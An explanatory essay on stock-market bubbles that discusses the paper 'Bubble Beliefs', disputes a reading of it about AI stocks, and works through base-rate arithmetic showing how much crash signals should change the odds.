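*Bubble Beliefs*, an October 2025 paper by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood, examines what experts said about individual US shares that soared and then crashed. According to the abstract, published in The Capital Spectator, analysts expected exceptional profit growth as prices rose, few investors bet against the shares, and the press rarely used the word "bubble", even during the crash. Crash risk was highest when forecasts were most optimistic.

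Klement reads too much into the paper in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* by treating widespread talk of an AI bubble as a reason not to expect a sudden fall in AI stocks. The press may rarely mention bubbles in individual shares because it rarely writes about most shares, whereas it covers AI constantly. The finding about forecasts also points towards such a fall, since by June 2026 analysts expected faster long-term profit growth for the S&P 500 than at the dot-com peak.

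### How much one signal should change the odds

Even if a signal appeared before most crashes, calculating the risk of another one also requires knowing how often the signal appeared when no crash followed and how common crashes are.

Suppose 14% of two-year periods contain a crash, a base rate for US industries taken from Greenwood and colleagues. Suppose also that a signal, such as heavy share issuance, appears before 80% of crashes and in 40% of periods without one (both percentages are invented). Out of 1,000 periods, 140 would contain a crash, and the signal would appear before 112 of them. It would also appear in 344 of the 860 periods without a crash, so 112 of the 456 signals, or about 25%, would come before a crash.

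The same signal means different things in different markets:

| Starting point | Chance of a crash before looking at the signal | With the signal | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any US industry, over two years | 14% | 25% | 5% |
| A US industry that has doubled, over two years | 53% | 69% | 27% |
| Any national market, over five years | 6% | 11% | 2% |
| A national market that has doubled in three years, over five years | 10% | 18% | 4% |

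In the first two rows, a crash means a 40% fall from any peak, and in the last two it means that a market was worth less than half its starting value after five years. The odds of a crash roughly double after the signal in every row, but a crash remains unlikely in three of the four.

Several signals are stronger evidence than one only if each adds new information. If three independent signals of this quality appeared in an ordinary industry, the chance of a crash would rise from 14% to 57%. But high prices, rising interest rates and heavy share issuance are not independent. Companies sell shares because prices are high, and a boom that raises prices may also lead the Fed to raise rates. If the second and third signals were only consequences of the first, the chance would be 25%, the same as with the first signal alone.
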